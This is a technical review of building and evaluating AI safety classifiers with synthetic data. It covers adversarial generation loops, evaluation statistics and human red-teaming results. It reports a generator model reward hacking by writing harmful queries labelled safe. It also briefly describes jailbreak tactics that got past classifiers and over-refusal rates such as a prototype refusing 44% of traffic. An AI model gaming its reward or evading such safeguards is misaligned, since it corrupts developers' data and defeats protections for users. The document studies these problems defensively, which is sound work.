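Nasrabadi trained classifiers on 500, 1,000, 10,000 and 42,000 examples. F1 rose at every step, most of all between 1,000 and 10,000. Nasrabadi doesn't give a score for each round of labelling, but if the rounds follow the same pattern, the early ones help most. This is only a rough guide because the experiment varied the number of examples, not how they were chosen.

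### Apple's adversarial loop

Active learning can only select from queries that already exist. Apple's loop writes new ones aimed at the classifier's weaknesses.

Ilin and colleagues train their small classifier and calculate its loss on every training example. They drop the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors. They then select the remaining examples with above-average loss, which they consider hard but learnable. They fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter generator on this selection, have it write 10,000 new queries, and train the classifier further on those.

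Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 2.5 and 3.2. The rule drops the last two. The average of all ten is 0.8, so only the example with a loss of 0.9 qualifies. If the average covers only the remaining eight, it is about 0.29 and three examples qualify. The paper's wording allows either reading. Under the first, a few mislabelled examples can raise the average enough to exclude most of the useful ones.

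The team also tried training the generator with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that received high numerical rewards. The reward was the classifier's loss, so queries that the classifier got wrong received higher rewards. The table shows how the classifier performed on ToxicChat at each stage.

| Stage | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop, trained on cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
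| After 10,000 queries from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| With two rounds of reinforcement learning | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The classifier's AUPRC rose by 4.6 points after the generator was fine-tuned. Reinforcement learning brought no further gain, and after its second round the classifier was worse on both measures than before the loop began. Ilin and colleagues conclude that the gains tend to level off after one iteration. They don't compare the fine-tuned generator with an untuned one, so the first gain may come partly from having 10,000 more queries.

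### How AUPRC can rise while F1 falls

Because AUPRC ignores the threshold, a classifier can rank queries better and still get a lower F1. Take two harmful and four harmless queries and a threshold of 0.5:

| | Harmful | Harmless | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| After | 0.95, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.57 | 1 |

The second classifier ranks every harmful query above every harmless one, so its AUPRC is perfect. But nearly all its scores have gone up, and it now raises three false alarms. Moving the threshold to 0.85 would bring its F1 to 1.

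Something similar probably happened at Apple. After the fine-tuning stage, F1 on HarmBench rose from 0.839 to 0.874. F1 on this benchmark depends only on recall, so recall rose from about 72% to 78%, which means the classifier was flagging more queries. On ToxicChat, where about 93% of queries are harmless, the added false alarms can easily outweigh the gain in recall.

A new threshold might therefore have fixed the classifier from the fine-tuning stage, but it couldn't have fixed the one from the last stage, because that classifier's ranking had also become worse.

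### Why the reward produced wrong labels

Reinforcement learning didn't help, which surprised Ilin and colleagues until they read the generated queries. The generator had begun to write unsafe queries when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. This is called reward hacking, where a model scores well in a way its developers didn't intend.

The reward makes this almost inevitable. For a query $x$ with intended label $y$, it is

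$$r = -\ln p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the developers ask for safe queries and get these three:

| Query with the intended label "safe" | Classifier's probability of "safe" | Reward | Reward relative to batch |
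|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake recipe | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.92 |
| Warning to a grandmother about scams | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.47 |
| Actual scam message | 0.01 | 4.61 | +1.39 |

The developers want harmless queries that the classifier gets wrong, like the warning. But the scam's reward is five times as high, so the warning's reward is below average and training makes such warnings less likely. The classifier then learns from scams labelled "safe".

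Apple's instructions probably made this easier. For safe queries, Apple told the model only to write a prompt that sounded human-written, under a system message calling for safe and respectful output. No seed query tied the result to a topic or a label. Of the five "safe" queries that Ilin and colleagues print, one asks how to manipulate people, but another asks for a history presentation on the causes of mass shootings in the United States, which is a reasonable hard negative.

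The generator could also drift into gibberish of the kind that the earlier filters have to catch. This happened quickly with two less constrained training methods. GRPO as Apple used it slows the drift by penalizing the generator for moving too far from a reference model. But that reference is the generator from the previous iteration, so small drifts can add up from round to round, which may partly explain why the second round did so much damage.

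### Do more rounds help when the label is safer?

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward but ties every query to a labelled seed. An uncensored model, the generator, rewrites each seed eight times in a chosen language, with one instruction for safe seeds and another for unsafe ones. The researchers add the rewrites that the classifier gets wrong to the training set. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the generator on pairs of rewrites, so that it favours the kind the classifier got wrong. Each round, they retrain the classifier from scratch and keep all the seeds.

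They also prove that the process converges, provided the penalty for drifting from the original generator is strong enough. At the end point, neither model can do better by changing alone. The proof takes for granted that a rewrite has its seed's label. At the end point, the classifier's probability for a text $\tilde{x}$ is simply the share of times that the text came from a seed with label $y$:

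$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{\text{how often } \tilde{x} \text{ comes from seeds labelled } y}{\text{how often } \tilde{x} \text{ comes from any seed}}$$

If the generator produces the same scam 30 times from unsafe seeds and 10 times from safe ones, the classifier converges to a 75% probability of "unsafe", even if the scam is obvious. So the theorem guarantees that the loop converges, but not that the resulting labels are right.

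The first round brought large improvements in French, German and Spanish. After the second, scores in the three languages were close together and nearer to the English scores. Most of the improvement probably came from adding non-English data, which the seeds lacked. English made up 81% of the roughly 2 million seeds but only 13% of the first round's synthetic data. Translating the English seeds might have achieved much of the same improvement without adversarial training.

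A Chinese guard model shows more clearly what each round adds. In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 405,007 training examples. In the first round, an untuned generator rewrote each example four times. In the second, they tuned the generator to prefer rewrites that the classifier had misclassified and that the generator itself had rated at least 3 out of 5 for quality. In each round, they trained a new classifier from scratch on the original data plus the latest rewrites. The table shows F1 on their own test set.

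| Classifier size | Original data | Round 1 | Round 2, standard DPO | Round 2, adjusted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.638 | 0.774 | 0.726 | 0.827 |
| 4 billion | 0.799 | 0.855 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| 8 billion | 0.789 | 0.844 | 0.889 | 0.898 |

The first round brought the largest gain at every classifier size, even though it only added more rewrites and didn't target the classifier's mistakes. The second round, which did target mistakes, added another 4 to 5 points with the adjusted method. With standard DPO, it made the smallest classifier almost 5 points worse.

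The adjusted method changes how strongly the generator is held to its original behaviour. When it already separates good rewrites from bad ones by a wide margin, the penalty for drifting grows, and when it struggles, the penalty shrinks. If $\beta$ is the usual penalty, $g$ the current batch's gap between preferred and rejected rewrites, and $\bar{g}$ the running average, the new penalty is

$$\beta \times \frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(\bar{g})}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

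With a gap of 2 and an average of 1, the penalty rises by about 20%. That modest change determined whether the second round helped or hurt the smallest classifier, which suggests that these loops are fragile.

Yu and colleagues' second round worked much better than Apple's, probably in part because of the link to a labelled seed and perhaps also because of the quality rating. However, their test set came from the same pipeline as the original training data, so some of the gain may not carry over to other text.

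The gains from repeated rounds seem to level off in longer loops. *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail for AI agents. Most of the improvement came by the guardrail's second update, when the average success rate of attacks was 64 percentage points lower than with no guardrail. After that, the rate stayed between about 33% and 38%. The attacker still made small gains, and one retrained version raised its success rate against the second guardrail from 31.2% to 35.9%. All these figures come from the 65 cases used in training, so they show how the attacker and guardrail performed against each other over the rounds, but not how well the guardrail would do on new attacks.

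### Aiming for realism instead of difficulty

Apple's generator could earn its reward with text that no user would write. *Fence*, from JPMorgan Chase, uses a loop that aims for realism without changing any model's weights. A language model called the discriminator receives one real and one synthetic query, labels each and explains its labels. Another model sorts these explanations into features that made the synthetic query look fake and features that made it look real, then rewrites the generator's prompt to get fewer of the fake-looking features and more of the realistic ones.

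The researchers first tried to improve the discriminator's prompt as well. But all the real queries were harmless and all the synthetic ones were harmful, so the revised prompts made the discriminator look for harmful content. That test separates the two groups perfectly but doesn't measure whether the harmful queries sound real, so the researchers left the discriminator's prompt unchanged.

They then compared classifiers trained on data from the full loop with classifiers trained on the same number and mix of examples from a single pass. The test sets consisted of real queries with human labels.

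| Task | Macro-F1, single pass | Macro-F1, full loop |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting off-topic questions | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Detecting prompt injection | 0.86 | 0.92 |

This is better evidence than Apple's that repeated rounds help, because the amount of data stayed the same. On the off-topic task, though, the single-pass classifier had barely learned anything, which left a lot of room for improvement. The test set had 154 acceptable queries and 46 off-topic ones, so a classifier that never flagged anything would get a macro-F1 of about 0.44. With so few off-topic queries, the size of the gain is also uncertain.

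*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) trains generators to write text that is both realistic and harmful. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other, with a separate small generator for each type of toxic text. Each generator's training alternates between two steps. In the first, it learns to write text whose embedding is far from those of a set of neutral sentences written by a language model. In the second, it learns to write text that the discriminator classifies as a real example of its type.

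Each step limits the other's failures. A discriminator trained on real posts should reject gibberish, even though gibberish is far from any neutral sentence. The other step guards against polite sentences, which may sound real but are too close to the neutral examples. Li and colleagues considered adding the two goals together, but their values changed so much during training that no fixed weighting worked well.

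They trained classifiers on four hate speech datasets, replacing half of the labelled training data with generated text. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over the datasets.

| What fills the other half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.532 | 0.552 |
| Back-translation | 0.547 | 0.563 |
| Mistral, with five examples in the prompt | 0.548 | 0.565 |
| ToxiGAN | 0.552 | 0.573 |
| The real labelled posts | 0.548 | 0.576 |

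*ToxiGAN* scored higher than the other generated data and about the same as the real posts, but it beat simply prompting Mistral by less than a point. Leaving out the step that moves text away from the neutral sentences lowered the score by a little under a point, so that step accounts for roughly the whole lead. For many developers, a gain this small won't justify training a GAN.

### Revising the rules

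New queries can't correct a wrong or missing rule. After Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of traffic, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded their list of harmless topics.

Some entries, such as "accessing a college laboratory", overlap with the rules on chemical weapons and seem to have been added in direct response to false alarms. Those rules alone would not have led a generator to write queries about such topics.

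In the bank-message example, a developer might notice that the classifier blocks companies' anti-fraud training, decide to allow it, and add a category for it. If 300 earlier queries about staff training are labeled "unsafe", they will contradict the new examples, so the developer has to relabel or remove them. The test set needs the same correction, because otherwise a classifier that follows the new rule will appear to have become worse.

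Another round of training data can't fix every failure. In Anthropic's test with human attackers, one report seemed to show an attack that worked on every question. The cause was a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer, so retraining would not have fixed it.

### What happens when models keep learning from generated text?

If a generator learns from its own earlier output, rare content can disappear. Suppose a set of 100 queries contains one romance scam, and the generator learns to reproduce the set's proportions exactly. The chance that its next 100 queries contain no romance scam is

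$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If the next generator learns only from those queries, it has no romance scams to imitate. A larger set delays the loss of romance scams but doesn't solve the problem, because any kind of harm that appears about once in the set has the same 37% risk of disappearing each round. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov et al., 2024), which *Fence* cites as a reason for caution, found that models trained on earlier models' output lose the rarest content first, an effect researchers call model collapse.

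If the developer keeps the original examples in every round, the romance scam stays in the data and the next generator can still learn from it. But its share falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 if nine rounds each add 100 generated queries with no romance scams. The developer can offset this by showing the generator each category equally often, or by giving real examples more weight in training.

Real examples do less to fix wrong labels. If 10,000 correctly labelled real queries are mixed with 800,000 generated ones whose labels share a systematic error, the real ones make up only about 1% of the data. They help more if the developer uses them to check the generated labels.

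The loops described here differ in how well they follow this advice. Deng and colleagues keep about 2 million public examples throughout. Yu and colleagues keep their original training set and discard the first round's rewrites before the second, so errors in those rewrites don't accumulate. But that original set was largely synthetic and included only 3,697 of the 46,742 real user prompts the team had collected. Apple's final training step apparently used the 10,000 generated queries alone, which may help explain why the classifier's scores shifted so much on real users' queries in ToxicChat.

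### When to stop

The classifier's performance on each round's new queries is a poor guide to whether to run another round. In Apple's loop, a high loss on those queries could mean they were usefully difficult or their labels were wrong. To decide, a developer needs a fixed set of human-labelled queries that never enters the generator's prompt or training data. If that set is used to choose which round to keep, a separate one should provide the final score, because picking the best of several rounds favours lucky results.

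It is easy to read too much into small gains on such a set. Suppose it has 500 harmful queries, and the new classifier catches 20 that the old one missed but misses 12 that the old one caught. Recall rises by 1.6 points. If the two classifiers were equally good, the two counts would typically differ by about $\sqrt{20 + 12} \approx 5.7$, so a difference of 8 could easily be chance. Stopping after two rounds in a row without a clear gain would be reasonable.

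The comparison should also hold false alarms constant. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits:

- On real conversations with several turns, the system could wrongly refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more than a chatbot without classifiers.
- On real single questions, it could wrongly refuse at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a test set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, it could wrongly refuse at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded chatbot.

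Resetting each round's thresholds under the same limits keeps a shift in scores like Apple's from being mistaken for a loss or a gain. Checking limits this strict requires many harmless examples. Anthropic measured a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals, but the same increase would be less than one extra refusal across 200 conversations.

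A later classifier can also miss attacks that an earlier one caught. *RvB* (2026), which sets an attacker against an adaptive guardrail, measures how well each version of the guardrail blocks attacks from other rounds, along with its false-positive rate. Any developer can do the same by saving each round's verified attacks. If recall rises on the latest attacks but falls on those from the first round, the loop is replacing one weakness with another.

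Someone should also read a sample of each round's new queries before training on them. If 30 of 200 "safe" queries are harmful, label noise is around 15%, and the developer should fix the generator before continuing. Ilin and colleagues found the reward hacking in their system by reading the output after getting disappointing scores. *Fence* stops when it reaches a maximum number of runs or when the prompt-rewriting model's output indicates little room for improvement. The maximum is a sensible limit on cost, but developers should measure the gain rather than rely on the model's assessment.

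These checks can be combined into a condition for releasing each new version. In the SecWest conference talk *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes agents that keep attacking a live classifier. Verified misses and wrongly blocked prompts go into retraining, but the new model replaces the old one only if recall does not fall and false positives stay within a set limit. The talk's abstract gives no figures, so we don't know how often a new model passes.

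The loop may have to restart when the rules change or a new kind of attack gets through. The new round can be small, since Peng and colleagues needed only one example of a new jailbreak strategy to block most similar attacks.

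## How much do classifiers gain, and does the gain hold on real traffic?

A classifier trained on synthetic data can do well on a synthetic test and badly with real users, so the measured gain depends on the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) is mostly about testing chatbots, but its warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" applies equally to classifiers.

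### Splitting the data fairly

Suppose a developer has 1,000 seeds with ten versions of each, and sets aside a random fifth of the 10,000 queries as a test set. The chance that a test query's nine other versions all landed in the test set too is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million, so practically every test query has another version of the same seed in the training data. The classifier can then get a high score by remembering the seeds. To prevent this, the developer should assign each seed, with all its versions, to either the training set or the test set. Near-identical seeds, such as two red-teamers' versions of the bank-code request, should also go in the same set.

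A large synthetic test set also contains less evidence than its size suggests. Take 10,000 test queries made from 200 seeds, with 50 versions of each. If the classifier's mistakes on two versions of the same seed have a correlation of $\rho$, the test set is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10{,}000}{1 + 49\rho}$$

independent queries. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 392. A measured recall of 90% would then have a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with 0.6 points for 10,000 independent queries.

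Splitting the data by seed still leaves the same types of transformation in the training and test sets. If both sets include translated queries, for example, the test can't show how the classifier would handle a type of transformation it wasn't trained on. To test that, the developer has to keep a whole type of transformation out of the training data.

Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, built using only techniques and text transformations that were absent from the training data. Some were entirely new, and some targeted systems protected by classifiers. But all the attempts sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test measures whether the classifiers recognise a familiar harm when the jailbreak technique is unfamiliar. To test whether a classifier recognises an unfamiliar harm, a developer would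 have to leave a whole category, such as romance scams, out of the training data.

Even the disguises may be less unfamiliar to the classifiers than they seem. The classifiers that read responses did better on these attempts than on the ordinary test, and Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. The new transformations changed the prompts, so the chatbot's replies weren't necessarily unusual. The new attacks also tended to make the chatbot write worse replies, which probably looked more suspicious.

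A classifier can also learn the personal habits of individual attackers, so Cunningham and colleagues tested their later classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They weakened this split slightly by using the same test set to choose the weights when they combined two classifiers. That probably made little difference to the best pair, because equal weights did nearly as well.

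### Apple's million queries

Ilin and colleagues added between 100,000 and 1 million synthetic queries to their original training data and tested how much this helped. Each cell gives F1, then AUPRC.

| Added queries | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.632 / 0.702 | 0.492 / 0.442 | 0.846 / 1 | 0.829 / 0.899 |
| 100,000 | 0.627 / 0.697 | 0.589 / 0.666 | 0.859 / 1 | 0.776 / 0.862 |
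| 200,000 | 0.650 / 0.737 | 0.581 / 0.644 | 0.859 / 1 | 0.813 / 0.894 |
| 500,000 | 0.661 / 0.743 | 0.560 / 0.656 | 0.867 / 1 | 0.796 / 0.875 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.647 / 0.746 | 0.554 / 0.565 | 0.881 / 1 | 0.855 / 0.890 |

The ToxicChat results are the most interesting because the queries come from real users. The first 100,000 generated queries raised F1 by almost 10 points and AUPRC by 22. Adding another 900,000 then lowered F1 by 3.5 points and AUPRC by 10.

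AUPRC may have fallen because the generated queries far outnumbered the real ones. If the original data included ToxicChat's training half of about 5,000 queries, these made up at most 5% of the training set after the first 100,000 additions and at most 0.5% after a million. The large gain from Apple's similarity filter also fits this explanation. The share of unsafe queries is a less likely cause. Half the generated queries are unsafe, compared with about 7% of ToxicChat, so adding more could make the classifier score queries as unsafe too often. But if that raised every score by a similar amount, the ranking wouldn't change, and neither would AUPRC.

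On WildGuardMix, F1 dropped by 5 points and then recovered, ending 2.6 points above where it started. AUPRC never got back to its starting value of 0.899, so a million generated queries didn't help the classifier rank these prompts. Moving the threshold might have produced the same gain in F1.

F1 on HarmBench rises steadily, but this is weak evidence of a better classifier because the test has no harmless queries. F1 there equals $2R/(1 + R)$, where $R$ is recall, so recall rose from about 73% to 79%. The classifier may just have flagged more queries of every kind, including harmless ones.

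Ilin and colleagues say that augmentation alone beat the best earlier results on HarmBench and WildGuardMix. But on WildGuardMix, their classifier already scored 0.829 with no added queries, well above the earlier best of 0.758. On HarmBench, the earlier score came from a version of the test that also included safe examples, so the two scores aren't comparable.

The fluctuating scores on WildGuardMix also suggest that chance plays a role, and Ilin and colleagues give only one score for each amount of data. Training settings can matter even more. In a separate experiment, the same small model scored 0.23 on ToxicChat without any added queries, compared with 0.49 here. The only difference they mention is a three-epoch limit on training in the later experiment. This 26-point gap is more than twice the F1 gain from the first 100,000 queries.

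For a developer, the sensible lesson is to generate 100,000 or 200,000 queries and measure again before paying for a million.

### ShieldGemma's 10,500 examples

By contrast, Google's team generated about 120,000 examples but trained *ShieldGemma* on only 10,500, all labeled by humans, plus some copies with swapped identity terms. The table compares AUPRC rather than F1 because Google reports F1 at the best possible threshold and Apple apparently doesn't.

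| Classifier | Parameters | Training examples | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.3 billion | Original data + 100,000 | 0.697 | 0.666 |
| Apple | 0.3 billion | Original data + 1,000,000 | 0.746 | 0.565 |
| HarmAug student | 0.4 billion | WildGuardMix + 100,000 | 0.879 | 0.755 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 10,500 | 0.887 | 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 10,500 | 0.886 | 0.811 |
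| Llama Guard 1 | 7 billion | About as many as ShieldGemma | 0.847 | 0.626 |

The comparison isn't fair enough to show that 10,500 carefully labelled examples beat a million careless ones. Even the smallest ShieldGemma model has about seven times as many parameters as Apple's classifier, and it takes the rule as input along with the text. For the OpenAI Moderation test, Google's team gave ShieldGemma OpenAI's own definitions of each harm, while Apple's classifier used only what it had learned about harm in training.

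Size alone doesn't explain the gap, though. HarmAug's student is only slightly larger than Apple's classifier and did far better on OpenAI Moderation. It learned from a large guard model's judgements, so better labels may explain part of the difference. The base models and training methods also differed.

The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma beat Llama Guard 1, which is similar in size and was trained on a similar number of examples, by an average of 10.8 points on the two public tests. Google built ShieldGemma on a newer base model, so the gain can't be attributed to the data alone. Increasing ShieldGemma's size from 2 to 27 billion parameters added less than 2 points on average.

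Google's team didn't vary the amount of training data, so the results don't show whether 5,000 examples would have been enough or 50,000 would have been better.

### When more data does help

Anthropic's results on adding more training data are much more encouraging. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on increasingly large subsets of their synthetic data, setting the threshold each time to keep false positives within the same limits. Recall on jailbreaks improved substantially with more data and generally improved with more kinds of transformation. Larger classifiers also did better. Because the false-positive limits stayed fixed, the classifiers couldn't have gained just by flagging more, as Apple's may have done on HarmBench.

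Several differences could explain why volume helped Anthropic more than Apple. Anthropic's classifiers covered a single narrow subject, started from more capable models and learned from detailed rules about both allowed and disallowed content. Anthropic also measured recall on artificial jailbreaks about the same subject as the training data, while ToxicChat contains messages from real users. Recall on real harmful traffic might level off much sooner as volume grows.

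The drop in successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% is relative to a chatbot with only its own safety training. Sharma and colleagues also compared the finished system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet used as a classifier without extra training, prompted with instructions alone, instructions to reason first, or 32 examples from the synthetic data. The trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks, caused fewer extra refusals and used less computation. This is good evidence that training on the generated data added something that prompting a capable model couldn't.

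The main test used complete replies, which makes the system look slightly better than it would be in practice. A live classifier has to stop a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Sharma and colleagues cut off blocked replies at the point where the classifier would have stopped them, and found that in 117 of about 10,000 attempts the user would already have received harmful information.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a system that includes a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's activations. They trained the probe on about a quarter of their data and found that more examples didn't improve it. The probe learns one weight for each activation, so it has far fewer weights to adjust than a full language model, and more data probably stops helping it sooner. The finding may not apply to the larger classifier in the same system.

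### What happens when people attack the system

Unlike a fixed list of jailbreaks, people can adapt their attacks to the classifier. To test their prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

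On a random tenth of the attackers' queries, attacks succeeded 14% of the time with only the chatbot's own safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. But the prototype also refused almost half of ordinary traffic, and a system that refuses so much ought to stop many attacks. The improved version did even better on the same queries, with far fewer false alarms. However, these queries were an easier test for the improved version because the attackers had written them to beat the prototype.

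Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate what partial protection is worth. Suppose somebody needs the chatbot's help with every step of a long process, and a step works 95% of the time with a full answer but 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They assume, from their most successful attacker's results, that the protected chatbot gives a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. Each step then works with probability

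$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The chance of completing ten steps is $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ without the classifiers and $0.77^{10} \approx 7\%$ with them. The ratio between the two grows quickly with more steps. Sharma and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no retries, whereas a real attacker who fails can ask again.

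Later attackers got past the first system by spreading a request across a longer text or having the chatbot disguise its reply. Cunningham and colleagues then had people attack a rebuilt version of that system and three newer ones. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic flagged |
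|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the old system's rate, the 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence is much stronger for the newer designs combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities where the old rate would predict about 19. That comparison is still rough, because the questions and rewards changed over time. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

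### False alarms depend on who is asking

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but most of this almost eightfold drop came from something other than the newest design, such as different thresholds, rules or traffic. As the last column of that table shows, their rebuilt version of the old design flagged only 0.073% of real traffic. The 2025 figure was also uncertain, because with a sample of 5,000 conversations, sampling error alone makes anything from about 0.2 to 0.55 points plausible.

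The 0.05% figure is more precise because it comes from a month of production traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The researchers ran the system in shadow mode, in which a classifier scores live conversations without blocking them. Some of the flagged conversations were presumably harmful, so the false alarm rate was probably a little below 0.05%.

Averages like these don't show the large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues measured how often the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers blocked several kinds of text. WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

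| Text | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random conversations with Claude | 0.38 points more refusals |
| School and college chemistry questions (MMLU) | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, on top of the chatbot's own refusals |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26.05% |

A chemist could find this system nearly unusable even if its average false-alarm rate were very low. If 1% of all conversations were as technical as GPQA, they would add only 0.26 percentage points to the overall rate, and most other users would never notice a problem. Developers should therefore report false alarms separately for the professions closest to the prohibited subject. The WildChat figure may slightly overstate the false-alarm rate, because Sharma and colleagues used a model to select conversations about chemistry, and a few of those conversations may have deserved blocking.

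Classifiers can also flag public conversations at a different rate from a company's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems in their table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The same systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The WildChat rate was too high an estimate here, but it could easily be too low for a product with many chemists among its users.

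The developer also decides how many false alarms to accept. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened the "safety margin" around prohibited requests compared with earlier models. It accepted that the classifiers would block more harmless requests so that it could be more confident they would catch harmful ones. The 0.05% figure from January 2026 therefore doesn't show how often newer models refuse harmless requests.

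On real traffic, recall is much harder to measure than precision. If a system flags 0.05% of a million conversations, reviewers can read all 500 flagged ones and count the false alarms. To count the misses, they would have to search the other 999,500. Published recall figures therefore nearly always come from benchmarks or artificial attacks.

### Steering a model instead of prompting it

The tests so far vary the amount of data and how it is disguised, but a developer can also change how the generator produces harmful examples. In May 2026, Deshpande and colleagues tested activation steering, which pushes a model towards a behaviour by changing the numbers it computes internally while it generates text.

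The simplest of their four methods starts with pairs of examples, one that shows the unwanted behaviour ($x^+$) and one that doesn't ($x^-$). The researchers record the model's activations $h$ for each example and average the differences over $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\bigr)$$

They then add this vector to the activations as the model writes, multiplied by a chosen strength $\lambda$:

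$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

If toxic examples have average activations of (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), the steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 changes activations of (1, 2) to (2, 2), which moves them towards the toxic examples without changing the second number. Real activations have thousands of numbers. The method suits rare harms because it needs few examples. Deshpande and colleagues used 128 pairs for each behaviour, plus 200 examples for tuning.

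They studied toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness (answers that contradict or go beyond a source text). For each behaviour, they replaced the violating examples in an existing training set with steered text from OLMo-2-7B, an open model, and kept the acceptable examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter detector on the result and tested it on ordinary, unsteered examples. For comparison, they trained another detector on text the generator wrote in response to adversarial prompts. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random violating example above a random acceptable one.

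Steering beat prompting in only 41 of 136 configurations:

| Behaviour | Layers steered | Configurations that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | All | 19 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | One | 12 of 24 |
| Sycophancy | All | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | All | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | All | 0 of 28 |

The overall rate of 30% overstates how well steering works, because all the one-layer runs were for unfaithfulness, where steering worked best. Deshpande and colleagues also point out that the best configuration beat prompting for three of the four behaviours, but this compares the best of 28 attempts with a single prompting run. Even the best attempt did worse than prompting on toxicity, which is the closest of the four behaviours to what most safety classifiers detect.

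A loss of variety helps explain why strong steering often failed. As the researchers increased the strength, the model showed the intended behaviour more clearly, but its responses became more alike. Variety across the whole set fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, and fell sharply in most of them. The variety of vocabulary within a single response fell less. A reviewer who judged the responses one at a time could therefore approve all of them without noticing that they were nearly identical.

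The runs that showed the behaviour most clearly didn't produce the best detectors. Across the all-layer runs, success at showing the behaviour correlated negatively with the detector's AUROC. The combined score, which included variety, had only modest correlations with AUROC in these runs, but they reached 0.62 to 0.65 in the one-layer runs.

A larger generator didn't help. Deshpande and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did significantly better than the 32-billion-parameter one on a combined measure of success, coherence and variety in 8 of 16 comparisons, and significantly worse in 2. Both models come from the same family, so this may not hold for others. They also didn't train detectors on the larger model's text.

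These results give developers little reason to switch from prompting to steering when they want toxic or otherwise harmful queries. For subtler failures in a chatbot's answers, steering may be worth trying if the developer can test many settings.

### Harms the seeds never covered

Better generation can't do much for a harm that no seed represents. Suppose 70% of harmful traffic belongs to kinds that the seeds cover and the classifier catches 90% of it, but it catches only 20% of the rest. Overall recall is

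$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

If a million more paraphrases raised recall on the covered kinds to 99%, overall recall would reach only about 75%. If a few new seeds raised recall on the uncovered kinds from 20% to 60%, overall recall would reach 81%.

Apple's results on OpenAI Moderation look like an example of this. A million generated queries raised AUPRC from 0.702 to 0.746, with most of the gain coming from the first 200,000. The classifier from the adversarial loop reached 0.751, far below the 0.887 of the best earlier model that Ilin and colleagues list.

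OpenAI Moderation is also Apple's best test of an unfamiliar source, since Apple took seeds from both ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. The weak result could therefore come from harm categories missing from the training data or from unfamiliar web text. To separate the two, a developer could leave one category out of the training data and test on that category using the same kind of text as in training.

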